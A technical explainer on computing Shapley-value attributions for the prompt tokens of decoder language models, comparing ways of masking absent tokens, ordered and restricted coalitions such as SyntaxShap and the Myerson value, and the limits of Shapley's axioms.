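Replacing a removed token with another token keeps the rest of the text in place. This works fairly naturally for BERT, an older masked language model, because it was trained with a mask token throughout. Decoders are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and most have no mask token.

Software for decoders therefore has to use something else. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the token used to mask words in each of 50 open models. For Llama 2 and Mistral models, it was the token for unknown text. For Llama 3 8B, it was a reserved token, which developers set aside for possible later use. For most Qwen models and for OLMo 2, it was the end-of-text token, and for the base and chat versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B, it was a padding token for images.

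A reserved token presumably never occurs in the training data, so training gives its vector no particular meaning. The architecture doesn't treat the token as an absence, so later positions still attend to it and process its vector like any other. The masked position also attends to the text before it, so its vector can carry information about earlier words to later positions.

Masking a word with an end-of-text marker can do more than remove that word, because the marker has its own meaning. In training, it usually separates unrelated documents, so a model may have learned to give less weight to whatever comes before it. In an extreme case, two words each add 1 to the score, but the model ignores all text before an end-of-text marker. Masking the first word removes only that word, so v(second) = 1. Masking the second word also cuts off the first, so v(first) = 0. With v(none) = 0 and v(both)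 = 2, the attributions are 0.5 for the first word and 1.5 for the second. A neutral mask would give each word 1.

Padding tokens normally fill out short sequences so that software can process several at once, and the software hides them from attention. If it also hides a padding token that replaces a word, it is blocking attention rather than replacing the word. If it leaves the token visible, the model attends to a token that is normally hidden from it. Some software also numbers positions by counting only visible tokens, so hiding a padding token shifts later tokens to earlier positions and is equivalent to deleting the word. Two analysts who both say they "masked with padding" may therefore have computed Shapley values for quite different games.

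A word can also consist of several tokens. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. If the software replaces the whole word with one mask, later text shifts one position earlier in Llama but not in Qwen. Using one mask per token avoids the shift, but then the number of masks shows how many tokens are missing.

### A zero embedding

An embedding is the vector with which a token enters the first layer. Setting it to zero does not fully remove the token. A zero embedding means "no content" only at the first layer of some models, and even there the token can still take attention away from other tokens.

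In a model that adds no constants to its vectors before attention, a zero embedding has zero content and gets a score of zero from every later position. Softmax still gives it some weight, because e⁰ = 1. If the only other visible token has a score of 2, the zero embedding gets 1/(1 + e²), or about 12% of the weight. If the other token has a score of −2, the zero embedding gets about 88%. So the token that is supposed to be absent gets more weight when the other tokens' scores are lower.

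The masked position also picks up information in the first layer. All visible tokens have an attention score of zero there, so the position takes a plain average of their contents. From the second layer on, later tokens can attend to this blend of the earlier text. In models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each embedding, the input at the masked position isn't zero even before the first layer.

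### Blocking attention everywhere or only at the target

Blocking leaves the token in the input but sets its attention weight to zero. If the software does this at every layer and for every later position, the vectors at those positions contain nothing from the blocked token. The result is the same as deleting the token while keeping the other tokens' original position numbers, and no new token takes its place. This is perhaps the closest a decoder comes to running without the token.

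Blocking attention can remove every token of the prompt except the last. The model computes its prediction from the last position, and a position keeps its own vector whatever it attends to. The last tokens usually belong to a fixed template, so they don't need to be players.

Blocking the token only at the position that makes the prediction takes less compute, but it leaves the token's information in the vectors of the tokens in between. In the "not good" example, the vector at "good" may already include the negation, so the last position can still get it from there even if it no longer attends to "not".

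Suppose information about the combination reaches the last position only through that vector. Then blocking "not" only at the target leaves the score at −1.5, while blocking it everywhere gives 2, the score for "good" alone.

| | Blocked everywhere | Blocked at the target only |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(not) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| v(good) | 2 | −1.5 |
| v(both) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Attribution of "not" | −2 | −0.25 |
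| Attribution of "good" | 0.5 | −1.25 |

Both sets of attributions sum to −1.5. The second set shows which positions the last position read from, which would help someone studying where the model stores information but would mislead someone who wanted to know which word in the prompt made the verdict unfavourable.

Wei and colleagues tried a version of this as a cheap alternative to deletion. They run the model once on the full text and save its attention weights. To remove a unit u, they drop its terms at the target position in a single layer and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one again:

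$$a'=\sum_{j\notin u}\frac{w_j}{1-w_u}\,c_j$$

Here w_u is the total weight of the removed unit. The method repeats this calculation for all the parallel attention calculations ("heads") in that layer, then passes the result through a much smaller network to the output, skipping any later layers. This replaces a full run of the model for each removal, which would greatly reduce the computation needed for Shapley values because they require so many coalitions.

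Wei and colleagues state that this is an approximation, because removing a unit would also change the vectors of the units after it. They neglect these changes as "second-order effects". In the "not good" example, this change is nearly the whole effect of "not". They also trained a version of the small network to reproduce the log-probabilities from real deletions, using ten maths problems. That may correct errors that are similar across texts, but the network still receives vectors for later units that were computed with the removed unit present.

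Wei and colleagues treat this as an exploratory method and use deletion for their main results. On a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT's rankings scored up to 15–30% higher, depending on the model, than those of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that removes a sentence either by suppressing all attention to it or by deleting it. The two methods also differ in what they measure, so the comparison doesn't show that deletion is better than blocking. AttriCoT uses the log-probability of the sentence the model wrote, while Thought Anchors measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution shifts.

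Blocking a token in only one layer could also understate its effect because of self-repair. When researchers switch off an internal component, such as an attention head, later layers sometimes make up for part of the loss. If later layers can still attend to the blocked token, they may likewise recover some of its information. Wei and colleagues' small network couldn't capture this, since it skips those layers. If the software deletes the token or blocks it in every layer, the model can recover its information only from other words in the prompt. The evidence on self-repair is about internal components, so it is a weak reason to expect the same effect from masking part of the input.

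### Two tokens with equal weight

A token with zero content may still have a nonzero attribution, even when blocking removes all of its content. For example, a single attention step might give equal weight to two tokens, where token 1 has content 1 and token 2 has content 0. The score is the output, so with both tokens present it is the average of their contents, 0.5.

Suppose the software blocks absent tokens and rescales the remaining weights. Token 1 on its own then gets all the weight, and the output is 1. Token 2 on its own gives 0. With no tokens there is nothing to average, so the analyst has to choose a value; let v(none) be 0. The Shapley values are

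$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(0.5-0)=0.75,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(0.5-1)=-0.25$$

Suppose the software instead replaces an absent token with one that has the same attention weight and content 0. Token 1 alone then gives an output of 0.5, because half of the weight still goes to the replacement. The attributions become 0.5 and 0. Token 2 is a null player in this game because its content is already 0, so replacing it changes nothing, whereas in the blocking game adding it to token 1 halves the output.

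A real mask token may have a different weight from the token it replaces. Suppose its content is 0 but it gets three times as much weight as an ordinary token. Token 1 on its own then gives only 0.25, and token 2 gets a positive attribution because including it removes a mask that took even more weight from token 1.

| What stands in for an absent token | v(token 1) | Attribution of token 1 | Attribution of token 2 |
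|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blocked, weights rescaled) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Content 0, same weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Content 0, three times the weight | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

All three rows have the same model, input and total of 0.5. Only the treatment of absent tokens changes, yet token 2's attribution is negative in one row, zero in another and positive in the third. All three are valid Shapley values. The negative one is informative if the user wants to know whether token 2 draws attention away from token 1. But if a software default produced it, a user could easily mistake it for evidence that the content of token 2 counts against the output.

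Another option is to record the attention weights once and never recompute them. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) does this for BERT and for a similar model that classifies images. The method multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the output depends on it, sets negative dependencies to zero, and averages over all heads and layers. In one of the paper's games, the worth of a coalition is the sum of the resulting values for the tokens that are present.

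Absent tokens drop out of that sum and leave the other terms unchanged. Each token's Shapley value is therefore its own term in the sum, and averaging over coalitions does not change it. Eggen and colleagues call such a game a proxy, whose attributions describe the original model only as far as the proxy approximates it. A decoder has no classification token like the one they use, so an analyst would have to read from another position, such as the last one.

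### The first token as an attention sink

A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so it must always attend to something. When no earlier token is relevant, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the sequence, which every position can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and the start marker in Nguyen's experiment was one.

A sink makes the other tokens less sensitive to rescaling. If we add a sink with content 0 to the two-token example, giving it 80% of the weight and tokens 1 and 2 10% each, the output is 0.1. Blocking token 2 raises the output only to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, because most of the freed weight goes to the sink. If the sink is never blocked, tokens 1 and 2 get attributions of about 0.106 and −0.006. The negative attribution is about 5% of the size of the positive one, compared with a third without the sink.

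If the sink is itself a player, the results change a lot:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sink | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sink in the sequence | 0.75 | −0.25 | – | 0.5 |
| Sink always present | 0.106 | −0.006 | – | 0.1 |
| Sink is a player | 0.469 | −0.087 | −0.281 | 0.1 |

The sink has no content, but its attribution is almost three times the total score. This is because half the coalitions leave it out, and the other tokens then get far more weight than they ever have in normal use. In a real model, later layers would receive these unusually large contributions and might respond in ways that have little to do with the prompt.

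The start marker should therefore normally stay in place. Users cannot edit it, so they would gain little from knowing its attribution. In models without a start marker, the first ordinary token tends to become the sink. If that token is a player, its attribution may combine the effect of the word's meaning with the effect of its being the sink. Deleting it moves the next word into first position, where that word may become the sink, while replacing it puts the mask token first. An analyst can reduce the problem by starting every prompt with the same fixed text.

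### Changed inputs and expert routing

Masking can also change the output abruptly in mixture-of-experts models. Certain layers in these models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest for that token. A small change in a token's vector can change which experts are selected, and the output then jumps.

Nguyen's experiments with Integrated Gradients show how much this can matter. The method adds up gradients (the score's responses to small input changes) along a path of inputs, so it can miss a jump in the score. If the score is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the attributions sum to 0 even though the score rose by 1.

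For 60 questions on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, Nguyen measured this missing part as a percentage of the change in score. In one version the router chose experts again at each step, and in the other each token kept the experts chosen for the real input.

| Steps | Routing recomputed (median) | Routing frozen (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 200 steps, freezing the routing reduced the error for 57 of the 60 questions. When routing was recomputed, adding steps didn't reliably reduce the error. The median error was 56% with 20 steps, and it rose before it fell as steps were added. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models showed a similar pattern. Expert choice was therefore a major cause of the error, but probably not the only one, because some error remained with frozen routing.

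Masked coalitions probably also change the routing, but this is an inference from Nguyen's results, which don't test it. Integrated Gradients shrinks all the embeddings together, while a coalition replaces some tokens and leaves the others whole, so the routing could change more or less often than on Nguyen's path. The Shapley values also wouldn't show that the routing had changed. They are computed from the scores and not their gradients, so they include any jump in the scores and still sum to the correct total.

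Such a jump belongs in the attribution if the router sends "good" to different experts because "not" is missing, since that is part of how the model uses "not". It is an artefact if the routing changes because an odd mask token has disturbed the nearby vectors. Freezing the routing removes both effects, and it also sends the mask token through experts that the router chose for the original word, which the model would not do on its own.

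### Whether a mask token is neutral

Qin and colleagues claim that replacing a word with a dedicated mask token removes its meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim in the same words, and both papers apply it to decoders. If the claim were true, most of the problems with special tokens would disappear.

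The claim is hard to accept as it stands. Qin and colleagues list unknown-text, padding, reserved and end-of-text tokens, none of which is a mask token that the model learned to treat as a gap. For images, both papers warn that an average or zero value can add artificial information, such as grey or black dots. An unfamiliar token mid-sentence may be the closest equivalent in text. GPT-2, one of the models that Wang and colleagues study, originally had only one special token, the end-of-text marker, so any mask for it must be that marker, an ordinary token or something added later.

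The mathematics in these papers doesn't settle the question either. The papers break down the model's score into interactions, one for each group of words. In the basic version, the interactions are the coefficients of the unanimity games that determine the Shapley value. A theorem guarantees that they reproduce the score of every masked prompt exactly. But there are as many coefficients as scores, so this would be true even if the mask token made the scores meaningless. Another result, that a few interactions should account for most of the score, assumes the model performs well on masked inputs, which is close to what needs testing.

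Qin and colleagues changed details of a multiple-choice template, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and compared the interactions between words before and after. In their case studies, 60–80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. In one example where the answer did change, the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Since the Shapley value splits an interaction equally among its words, this change alone would lower each word's attribution by about 0.14.

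Qin and colleagues interpret such changes as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, which may be partly right. But their example question has 13 words as players, which gives 8,192 versions of the prompt, and a typical version has six or seven words replaced by mask tokens. When the answer to the full prompt stays the same, much of the instability may come from these heavily masked versions. It is unclear how much of that instability reflects the model's use of the words and how much reflects its reaction to unfamiliar mask tokens.

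Interactions between many words would magnify such reactions. An interaction between k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores. If the template change shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of s, the interaction shifts with a standard deviation of 2^(k/2) × s, which is 2s for two words, 4s for four and 32s for ten. Qin and colleagues found that interactions between many words were the least stable. Their full method involves an extra fitting step, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but random shifts in the masked scores would tend to produce the same pattern.

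Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Qin and colleagues report that larger models are generally less sensitive to the template. Among the Qwen3 chat models, sensitivity falls steadily with size except between the 4-billion and 8-billion versions, where it rises slightly from 1.484 to 1.499. The mask also changes between those two versions, from the end-of-text marker to the padding token for images. The rise could easily have another cause, but the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of the mask token. Qin and colleagues also found mixture-of-experts models more sensitive than ordinary ones, and masking could account for part of that difference by changing the routing.

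Wang and colleagues compared small models before and after distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. After distillation, fewer interactions had a noticeable effect. Training could also have changed how the small model responds to the mask token, which would affect the same measurement. However, ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce a similar drop, so further training alone probably doesn't explain it.

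A direct test of the claim would keep the model and prompts the same and change only the mask token. Llama 3 suits this test because it has many reserved tokens, none of which should mean anything. If attributions change when one reserved token replaces another, the difference can't come from the words in the prompt. Stable attributions would be weaker evidence, since all the reserved tokens could disturb the model in the same way. It would help to compare them with attributions computed by blocking attention to the masked word at all layers and positions, because blocking removes the word without adding a token.

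## Word order and restricted coalitions

Shapley's formula gives equal weight to every order in which words can join a coalition. "Good" therefore joins before "not" as often as after it, although an autoregressive model always processes "not good" from left to right. Leaving out some orders, or giving them less weight, could reduce the number of strange prompts to score, but it can also break an axiom or change what the attributions measure.

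### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst choose a probability w(π) for each joining order π. As before, P is the set of players ahead of i:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\bigl(v(P_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(P_{\pi,i})\bigr),\qquad \sum_{\pi}w(\pi)=1$$

Efficiency still holds because the contributions within any one order add up to v(all) − v(none). A null player still gets zero, and linearity still holds. Symmetry generally fails when the weights are unequal. The other three axioms hold for every choice of w, so they do not determine a unique attribution.

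The earlier example with a copied feature shows how much the choice can matter. Under the conditional value function, equal weights gave each feature 1/4, although the model uses only feature 1. Whichever feature joins first accounts for the whole increase in the score, so the attributions become (1/2, 0) if feature 1 always joins first and (0, 1/2) if feature 2 always does. In the second case, all the credit goes to the feature that the model does not use.

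Frye and colleagues suggest choosing the weights from causal knowledge about the data. Letting causes join before their effects gives more credit to root causes. In a model that predicts income from census data, they let age, sex, native country and race join before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict features that join later, such as marital status and occupation.

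The opposite order adds effects before their causes, so a cause gets only the credit that remains. For simulated college admissions, Frye and colleagues added the applicant's choice of department before gender. Gender got no credit when it affected admission only through department choice, but it did get credit when men also received more referrals, which the data didn't record.

### Causal Shapley values

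Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep equal weights and change the value function instead:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same notation for setting some of a model's inputs without changing the others. Heskes and colleagues use it for an intervention in the world, where changing the season also changes the temperature. Their value function is still an ordinary one, so all four of Shapley's axioms hold.

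For the copied features, the causal and asymmetric attributions depend on why the features agree:

| Reason the features agree | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Something else causes both | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) |

In the last row, changing feature 2 would not change feature 1 or the output, so the causal version gives feature 2 an attribution of zero. Nothing determines which feature should come first in the asymmetric version, so it gives both orders equal weight.

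Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values depend on causal links that have no effect. For example, a model might return 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. For an input with output 1, neither feature is informative alone, and each gets 1/4. If the analyst then adds a causal link of strength zero from feature 1 to feature 2, the data, the model and the causal values stay the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2 because feature 1 must now join first. Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric weights may suit events with a clear order in time, since people tend to credit the first event in a chain.

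### The cc-Shapley critique

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object to ordinary conditional attributions for a different reason, which is collider bias. Two independent causes become related once their common effect is known. In their main example, a patient's blood glucose depends on whether they have diabetes and on how many carbohydrates they ate at breakfast. A large breakfast gets a negative attribution for diabetes, as if it protected against the disease, when it is only another possible explanation for a high glucose reading. Martin and Haufe find that causal Shapley values also give breakfast a negative attribution.

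Their alternative observes the feature of interest but sets the features that are already present by intervention. Y is the outcome to explain:

$$\phi_i^{cc}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_i,do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_S)]\Bigr)$$

Setting the glucose level gives no information about diabetes, so breakfast gets an attribution of zero. This describes the disease better, but it is not clearly a better description of a model, because a good diagnostic model should lower its estimated probability of diabetes when the input shows that a patient with high glucose has just eaten a large breakfast. Martin and Haufe are mainly interested in the process behind the data, although they say their method can also explain a model's output.

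They acknowledge that their formula isn't based on a value function, because it treats the feature of interest differently from the others. The attributions therefore need not add up to the change in score. The earlier prompt with token a followed by token c, where the response depends only on the first token, makes this concrete. If we treat the order of the tokens as the causal order and the probability of the response as the outcome, the methods give:

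| | a | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, equal weights | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Asymmetric, in text order | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Causal | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The response's probability rises by 0.06, from 0.74 to 0.80, but the cc-Shapley values suggest a fall. Token c keeps its −0.12 because the formula still conditions on observing the token instead of setting it. The causal row comes from the same calculation as filling each gap using only the text before it.

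### Events, tokens and computation

All of these methods except ordinary conditional attribution need an order or a causal graph, and several can fit the same text. In "The street is wet because it rained", the rain came first, but the word "wet" comes before "rained". Suppose the score is 1 if the model recommends an umbrella and 0 otherwise, and the model recommends one whenever at least one of these words is present. If the words join the coalition in the order of the events, "rained" gets 1 and "wet" gets 0. If they join in text order, "wet" gets 1 and "rained" gets 0. The ordinary Shapley value gives each 1/2.

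The model's computation follows neither order exactly. When the model processes a prompt, it usually computes all positions in parallel, one layer at a time. "Wet" and "rained" enter the first layer together, and the last position can attend to both directly. Causal attention stops "rained" from changing the vector at "wet", but that alone doesn't make "wet" more important or justify adding it to the coalition first.

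Text order makes more sense for tokens that the model wrote than for tokens in a prompt. If someone changes an early sentence of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue from there, the later sentences may change too. But changing the third word of a user's prompt doesn't change the eighth. The user may also have written the last paragraph first, or software may have inserted a document between two older pieces of text.

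### Using only prefixes

If tokens may join only in text order, every coalition is a prefix, meaning the beginning of the prompt up to some token. A prompt of 20 tokens then has 21 coalitions instead of more than a million. Each token's contribution is the change in score when it is added:

$$\phi_i=v(x_{\le i})-v(x_{<i}),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=v(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

The sum of the scores telescopes, as it does within any single joining order. Every prefix is an ordinary input for an autoregressive model, without mask tokens, joined fragments or position shifts. If the target is a single next token, one run of the model can give all the scores, because the model predicts a token at every position.

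Frye and colleagues tried this order on a model that detects seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The attributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed spread over the whole recording. They then trained a separate model on each prefix, and each model's accuracy closely matched the sum of the attributions over its prefix. So the asymmetric values measured how much accuracy each step added beyond the earlier ones.

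In that experiment, every prefix had the same target, namely whether the patient was having a seizure. Cutting a language model's prompt short can change the question. Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris". After "The capital of", the model expects the name of a country, so "Paris" is very unlikely as the next word. One could instead let the model complete the prompt to its original length before scoring the answer. With invented but plausible numbers, the probabilities of "Paris" might be:

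| Prefix | "Paris" comes next | "Paris" follows the completed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| The capital of France | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| The capital of France is | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the first version, "is" gets 0.599 and "France" gets 0.0009. These numbers correctly show when "Paris" became a likely next word. But they would mislead a user who wants to know why the model named Paris and not Berlin, because "is" mostly made a city name likely to come next. In the second version, "France" gets 0.54 and "is" gets 0.

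The second version is the conditional value function applied to prefixes. It requires averaging over many sampled completions, although for prefixes the samples need no weights. Putting a fixed ending such as "Answer:" after every prefix takes less computation. The answer then always follows the same words, but in many coalitions a sentence breaks off just before the ending.

None of these versions changes how prefixes divide joint effects. If an effect needs several tokens, the last of them gets all of it. In the "not good" example, "not" gets −0.5 and "good" gets −1, so "good", which would be favourable on its own, gets most of the blame for the unfavourable verdict. If a model recommends a flat only when it is both "quiet" and "cheap", the second adjective gets all the credit. Swapping the adjectives moves the credit to the other one, even if the model treats both prompts alike. When two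 passages contain the same information, the first gets the credit instead.

Prefix attributions are therefore best read as a record of how the score changed along the text. They can help locate the sentence where an answer became likely, but they are not a good way to rank words by importance.

### Position as a second set of players

The orders in which players join a coalition determine how the calculation divides credit, but they don't measure whether word order affects the model's output. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) makes each word's position a separate player, so a text of n words has 2n players, one for each word's presence and one for each word's position. Shapley's axioms apply to this larger game in the usual way.

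Lu and Datta define an absent position in two ways. In the absolute version, words in present positions stay where they are, and the others swap places at random. If the text is "a b c d" and only the positions of a and b are present, the possible texts are "a b c d" and "a b d c". The relative version keeps a and b in the same arrangement but lets them move together, so "c a b d" is also possible.

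Suppose that reversing the words in "not good" changes the score from −1.5 to 0.5, and that moving a word on its own has no effect. The average score is −0.5 when both words are present and both positions are absent. If one or both positions are present, the absolute version preserves the order, because fixing one word in a two-word text leaves only one place for the other. The four-player Shapley values are about −1.92 for "not", 0.58 for "good" and −0.08 for each position, which sum to −1.5. The positions have small attributions even though reversing the words changes the score by 2, so a small position attribution doesn't prove that order hardly matters.

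The method can still distinguish models that ordinary Shapley values can't. Lu and Datta trained models on three rules: that a sequence begins with a repeated symbol, that it has two identical neighbours, or that it has any repeated symbol. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 meets all three. Ordinary Shapley values assigned all the credit to the two 1s in every case. The absolute version also assigned credit to their positions for the first two rules, but not for the third, where order doesn't matter. The relative version also distinguished the first two rules from each other.

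In another test, the attributions gave almost no credit to the order of "not" and "good" in two sentiment classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT. Lu and Datta confirmed that this was a real weakness by adding phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of sentences, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". Accuracy on positive sentences fell to 85% for both models, while two models with larger order attributions still classified all of them correctly.

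These tests covered recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, and models with bidirectional attention, but not autoregressive decoders. The definition does not exclude decoders, but doubling the number of players squares the number of coalitions, and most random rearrangements of a prompt are unlike anything a user would write. Lu and Datta deliberately accept such inputs to see how a model responds to disordered text. If a model gave the same neutral output for every disordered text, all positions would get equal credit, and in a long text they would together get nearly all the credit. The attributions would then be of very little use for identifying which words had to be in order.

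### SyntaxShap

Coalitions can also be restricted by grammar. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) does this with a dependency tree, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, usually with the main verb at the top. The method explains the next token predicted by an autoregressive model, and the score is the probability of that token.

The method works as follows:

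1. A parser builds the tree and assigns each word a level, starting with 1 at the top.
2. The allowed coalitions at a level contain all words from the levels above and any selection of words from that level.
3. To score a word, the software adds it to every allowed coalition from the levels above and to those at its own level that don't contain it. It then takes a plain average of the changes in the score.

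The SyntaxShap-W variant divides each word's result by the word's level, so words near the top count for more. Both variants require much less computation than the full Shapley calculation when the tree has many levels, because the software freely combines words only within the same level.

SyntaxShap satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom, but symmetry holds only between words at the same level. Like the sliding windows in llmSHAP, it does not satisfy efficiency. Efficiency fails because SyntaxShap averages over different sets of coalitions for different words. Amara and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that adding a word can lower a language model's score, but it also occurs when adding words never lowers the score. For example, suppose word B depends on word A, and the score is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A joins only the empty coalition and gets 0. B joins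 the empty coalition and {A}, changing the score by 0 and 1, so B gets 1/2. The attributions sum to 1/2 instead of 1. The average for B also requires a score for B without A, a combination that the tree was supposed to exclude.

SyntaxShap's attributions also depend on the grammatical scheme. Suppose "not" and "good" are the only players. If "not" depends on "good", SyntaxShap assigns 2 to "good" and −2 to "not". If both depend directly on the verb, "good" gets 0.5 and "not" still gets −2. Schemes differ on which structure to use for sentences like "The film was not good", so switching parsers could quadruple the attribution of "good" even if the model stays the same.

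Amara and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both small and old models by now. They kept the half of the words with the highest attributions, masked the rest, and measured how much probability the ten originally most likely next tokens lost. A smaller loss is better. On a set of general factual sentences, the results were:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | 0.687 | 0.578 |
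| SHAP's Partition method | 0.687 | 0.550 |
| Shapley values from all coalitions | not computed | 0.518 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.615 | 0.512 |

SyntaxShap clearly did better than choosing words at random. The comparison with Partition on Mistral is less informative, because Partition did no better than random there. On GPT-2, SyntaxShap's advantage over the full calculation was small, so the stronger argument for using it is that it needs less computation.

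A second test used 15 sentences with a negation that seemed not to affect the model's prediction, such as "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation third or lower in 12 sentences (80%), compared with 9 (60%) for the full Shapley calculation. The test assumes that the model hasn't used "not" if its prediction is inconsistent with it, but "not" could have changed the probabilities without changing the most likely token.

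Amara and colleagues restricted the method to fairly simple English sentences and left out any in which the tokeniser split a word. Longer texts would need a separate tree for each sentence, which could miss effects that depend on words in several sentences. This is a serious limitation for prompts that contain instructions and documents.

### The Myerson value

Restricting coalitions doesn't have to mean losing efficiency or uniqueness. In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson studied games in which players can cooperate only if a network connects them. If a coalition splits into unconnected groups, its worth is the sum of what the groups achieve separately. Write S/G for the connected groups into which the network G divides S, and subtract v(none) from all scores so that the empty coalition is worth zero. The restricted game is then

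$$v^G(S)=\sum_{C\in S/G}v(C)$$

The Myerson value is the ordinary Shapley value of this game. Myerson proved that it is the only rule under which the members of each connected component of the network share exactly what that component is worth, and removing a link changes the payoffs of the two players it joined by the same amount.

In the example with A and B, a link between the words gives each 1/2, which adds up to the full score of 1. The half that is missing under SyntaxShap therefore comes from its averaging rule, not from its use of a tree.

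In a longer chain, the network can give credit to a word that the model ignores. Let "film", "was" and "good" form a chain with "was" in the middle, and suppose the score is 1 whenever "film" and "good" are both present, with or without "was", and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. In the restricted game, "film" and "good" score 0 unless "was" connects them, so each of the three words gets 1/3. If we remove the link between "was" and "good", both words drop from 1/3 to 0, as Myerson's second property requires.

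For a language model, the restricted game avoids scoring scattered words together, because the software runs the model only on connected pieces and adds up the results. This assumes that the pieces' effects are additive. If the score is a probability and two separate pieces each raise it by 0.7, their total is 1.4, but a probability can't exceed 1. A wrong network can also hide the interaction that the user wants to explain. If it has no link between "not" and "good", the restricted worth of the pair is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. The Myerson values are then −0.5 for "not" and 2 for "good", which add up to a favourable score, although the model scores "not good" at −1.5.

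## What the axioms do and do not tell about the model

By Shapley's theorem, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies the axioms once the analyst has fixed the score, the players and the meaning of absence. Whether the axioms are desirable depends on what the attributions are for. Models that behave very differently can have the same Shapley attributions, so even desirable axioms don't establish that the attributions explain the model, although many users argue that they do.

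### Whether the axioms are desirable

The efficiency axiom makes sense when there is a total to divide. For example, a search company that shares the revenue from an answer among the documents in the prompt needs the shares to add up to the revenue. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if she deletes one sentence isn't dividing anything, so the effects she measures don't need to add up to the total. If two sentences are both necessary for an answer, deleting either one removes the whole effect, so the two deletion effects add up to twice the total.

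Efficiency constrains only the sum of the attributions, which must equal the change in score. Giving every token an equal share of that change satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, whatever the model does. Only the null-player axiom rules this out, so much of the connection between an attribution and a particular token depends on that axiom.

The null-player axiom gives zero to any token that changes no coalition's score, so a non-zero attribution proves that the token changed at least one score. A token that changes scores can also get zero, if its positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a prompt calls a chemical "not unsafe", the players are "not" and "un", and the score is 1 if the model gives a warning and 0 otherwise. The model warns about "not safe" and "unsafe" but not about "safe" or "not unsafe". Each player adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second,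 so both get zero, although deleting either one would produce a warning.

Researchers do make this mistake. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

### Three rules with the same attributions

Two tokens, A and B, can produce a score of 1 in several ways. The model may need both, either one may be enough, or each may add half of the score.

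| | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Attributions | Fall in score if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |

Someone who wants to edit the prompt needs to know which row applies, and the attributions are the same in all three. If r is the fall in score after removing A from the full prompt, then

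$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl(v(A)-v(\varnothing)\bigr)+\tfrac12\,r$$

Any attribution is therefore compatible with any r. For example, A has an attribution of 0.5 if removing it from the full prompt lowers the score by 10 and adding it to the empty prompt lowers the score by 9. The loss of information grows with the length of the prompt. For twenty tokens, the Shapley value reduces more than a million scores to twenty numbers.

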